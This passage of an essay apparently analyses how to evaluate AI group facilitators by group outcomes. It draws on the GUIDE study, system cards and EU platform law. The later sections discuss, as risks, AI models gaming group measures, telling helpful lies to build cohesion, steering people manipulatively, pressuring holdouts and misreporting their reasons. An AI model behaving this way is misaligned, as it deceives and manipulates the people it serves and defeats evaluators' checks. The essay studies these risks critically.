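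The researchers also didn't randomly assign groups to the two facilitators, but ran one study after the other with different people. The second set of participants began with a lower opinion of AI facilitators (3.93 against 4.10), and they may have differed in other ways that affected friction. Everyone had a facilitator, so we can't tell from the comparison whether either version is better than none.

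Ratings of the facilitator got worse even though friction decreased. People in the second study rated it 0.30 points lower for making the discussion productive, and the gap was still 0.21 and statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier attitudes. A developer who went by this rating would have kept the handwritten instructions. That might have been right, given the arithmetic errors, but the rating alone wouldn't have shown that the choice was between less friction and more help.

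GUIDE is therefore only partly an example of training on group outcomes. Most of its measures are averages of what individuals reported. Its judge imitates annotators who read each conversation only up to one decision and never learned how it turned out, so its verdicts are close to ordinary preference ratings. Group results entered only through the lessons drawn from recorded conversations. Of the 53 final rules, 25 came only from those lessons, 14 only from the judge's feedback and 14 from both. Removing the lessons and relying on the judge alone lowered performance by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But the judge also did the scoring in that test, so the result is weak evidence about what the human data contributed.

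The judge also assessed each decision separately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this can reward silence at each decision without counting the effect of a facilitator that rarely speaks. People who had expected a lot from the facilitator and were disappointed tended to be in conversations where it spoke less.

### What the laboratories report

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic reports safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity, and lists the same areas plus child safety for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI reports that, compared with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely, refuses fewer harmless ones, and applies limits for users under 18 more consistently.

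All of these results describe how a model responds to a request, rather than group outcomes such as how evenly people speak or whether they make better decisions together. "User wellbeing" could cover some effects on relationships, but it focuses on the individual user. The laboratories may measure more than they report under these headings. Google DeepMind researchers have run several large group experiments, but the charity study, for example, tested models already on the market.

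Developers could include a group result in a system card before there is agreement on how much weight it should get. The card could report how groups performed on one standard task with no AI, with the previous model and with the new one.

### A legal duty to look at civic discourse

European law already requires some companies to consider collective effects. Under the *Digital Services Act* (2022), very large online platforms and search engines must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. One of these risks, as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), is "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Because people engage in civic discourse together, a company can't assess it by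 asking users whether they are satisfied. The Act is a precedent for collective measures, although it concerns public debate rather than conversations among a few colleagues.

Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, reports that ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under the stricter rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) on August 31, 2026, after passing 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the duties apply from January 2027 and cover ChatGPT's search function, but it is unclear whether they cover ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that chat is a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. The designation will also let approved outside researchers request data to study these risks.

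Requiring companies to assess their effects doesn't guarantee that they will measure them. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) reviews the assessments that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in November 2025. The two organisations, which campaign for civil liberties and democracy, found long lists of safeguards but no baseline figures, no indicators of polarization and no way to check whether the safeguards worked. The companies mostly blamed bad actors and said little about how their own designs might push minority voices aside. The European board that oversees the process has so far declined to set benchmarks. It could ask for the results of a randomized test, such as one that measures whether a new AI feature changes the toxicity of what people write to each other.

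### Gaming the score

Any group score can improve for the wrong reasons. For example, toxicity falls if people stop posting, and average cohesion rises if the unhappiest member leaves. Großmann cites research in which training a model harder on an imperfect measure of quality first improved true quality and then reduced it. GUIDE's early judge had a similar flaw, since it rewarded speaking on a schedule.

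Models may learn to improve a measure of group outcomes without helping the group. This is a good reason to be careful, but not a reason to prefer ratings, which models can raise with flattery. Developers can train on some measures and keep others back for checking. If friction between members falls during training, for instance, developers can check whether members still disagree openly and whether anyone has left. This works only if the measures kept back don't share the flaws of those used in training.

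Choosing among a few finished models is also safer than training, because it gives errors less chance to add up. If five models are equally good and the test has random error, the top scorer will on average appear about 1.2 standard errors better than it is. With 1,000 versions, the figure is about 3.2. Retesting the winner with new groups corrects for this luck, but not for a measure that rewards the wrong thing.

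### Steering people for their own good

An AI could improve cohesion in the tool library by telling Ines that Joy admires her work, when Joy has never said so. The two might get on better afterwards. Kazeev and Phan call this the paternalism loophole. A system that learns only from outcomes can't distinguish good honest advice from a helpful lie. They therefore treat honesty as a limit rather than weighing it against the benefits of a lie.

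Honesty isn't enough, because an AI can steer people without saying anything false, for example by choosing whom to invite to speak or which point to repeat. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes an experiment in which software agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation across the network increased. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI also shapes the preferences people later use to judge it, so asking members afterwards whether they are happy isn't a complete safeguard. They want developers to control this influence, and one of their tests is whether people would, on reflection, endorse how they have changed.

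One way to apply that test is to show members the AI's rules and ask whether they would still want it in the group. This is possible with GUIDE because its playbook is in plain English and the model lists the rules behind each decision, though a model may not report its real reasons accurately. One rule is that when a member gives way, the facilitator should praise the values behind that member's original choice to "prevent latent resentment". Some groups would find this considerate and others manipulative.

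Steering how a group talks is easier to justify than steering what it decides. GUIDE's facilitator will not divide the money for a group or choose at random on its behalf. But a change in who speaks can also change the decision, so evaluators should check both the discussion and the decision.

### When one member loses

A group score can improve while someone in the group is worse off. If three members rate their psychological safety 4, 4 and 4 before an AI joins and 5, 5 and 3 afterwards, the average rises to 4.33. In GUIDE's negotiation game, players A and B can agree to share $9, which leaves C with nothing, or all three can share $10. Both outcomes count as successes on the measure of whether a group reached a deal.

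An AI trained to produce agreement may also put pressure on whoever is holding out. When one member's demands block a deal, a GUIDE rule has the facilitator restate what the group will lose if it doesn't reach one. To protect people who give in early, another rule has the facilitator ask them to explain their original view. Which rule matters more in practice would depend on how often the facilitator used each.

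Evaluators can reduce the risk by setting a minimum score for each member as well as for the group. In a group of three, the lowest score is usually below average even when nobody has a problem, so evaluators should compare it with the lowest score in groups without the AI. They should also check whether the same kind of person, such as someone writing in a second language, keeps doing worse across many groups. The GUIDE researchers couldn't check this because the only demographic information they collected was participants' type of work.

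Sometimes a group member ought to lose something. If Ines has been taking all the best Saturday shifts and an AI helps the others notice, her satisfaction will probably fall. A floor for each member should therefore protect people from exclusion and humiliation, not guarantee that everybody gets their way.

### Whose assistant is it?

Suppose Ines asks an AI in the group chat to write the most persuasive case for hiring Bruno, and the chat shows that Joy has serious doubts. A helpful assistant would write what Ines wants, while a facilitator would make sure the group hears from Joy. Ordinary ratings tend to favour the response Ines wants, because the person who asked is usually the one who rates it.

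Choosing or training models by group outcomes could make them give too little weight to the individual user. People have a right to argue for what they want, and a private assistant that secretly served everyone else's interests would betray the person relying on it. Human professions handle this by giving the job of representing one side to lawyers and the job of staying neutral to mediators. Both are acceptable as long as everyone involved knows which role each one has.

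The same approach could work for AI. A private assistant could help Ines make her case, but it shouldn't invent facts about Asha or misquote Joy. An AI that the whole group shares should follow rules all members can see, and it could offer Joy the same help it gives Ines. It's harder when one product does both jobs. An AI that helps Ines privately and then summarizes the debate for the group has a conflict of interest, even if its summary is fair.

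### Other people's messages

Measuring a group outcome raises the same consent problem as a test in an online community, because it requires data about people who never chose to use the AI. The GUIDE researchers asked every participant for consent, told them that an AI would be present, gave them animal names as pseudonyms, and kept their recruitment-site identifiers away from the models. These steps work for strangers who meet for an hour, but in a real team, a message about the drill that Marek broke would identify him even if his name were replaced.

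Companies can limit the data they collect. Counts of turns and replies are enough to calculate a Gini coefficient, and software can produce them without storing the text. Measuring uptake and deliberation quality requires a person or a program to read the messages, so it makes sense to do this with paid volunteers and keep only counts from everyday use.

Even an average can reveal one person's rating when the group is small. Suppose three volunteers, Ines, Marek and Joy, rate how safe they feel, and the average is 3.67. Their ratings add up to 11, so if Ines and Marek tell each other that they both answered 5, they know that Joy answered 1. Companies should therefore combine results from many groups before showing them to anyone, and an employer should never see the score of a single team.

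Privacy can also conflict with protecting minorities. A company that knows nothing about its users can't tell whether its AI keeps silencing the same kind of person. Paid tests can ease this conflict because participants can choose to give researchers information about themselves without their colleagues or employer seeing it.
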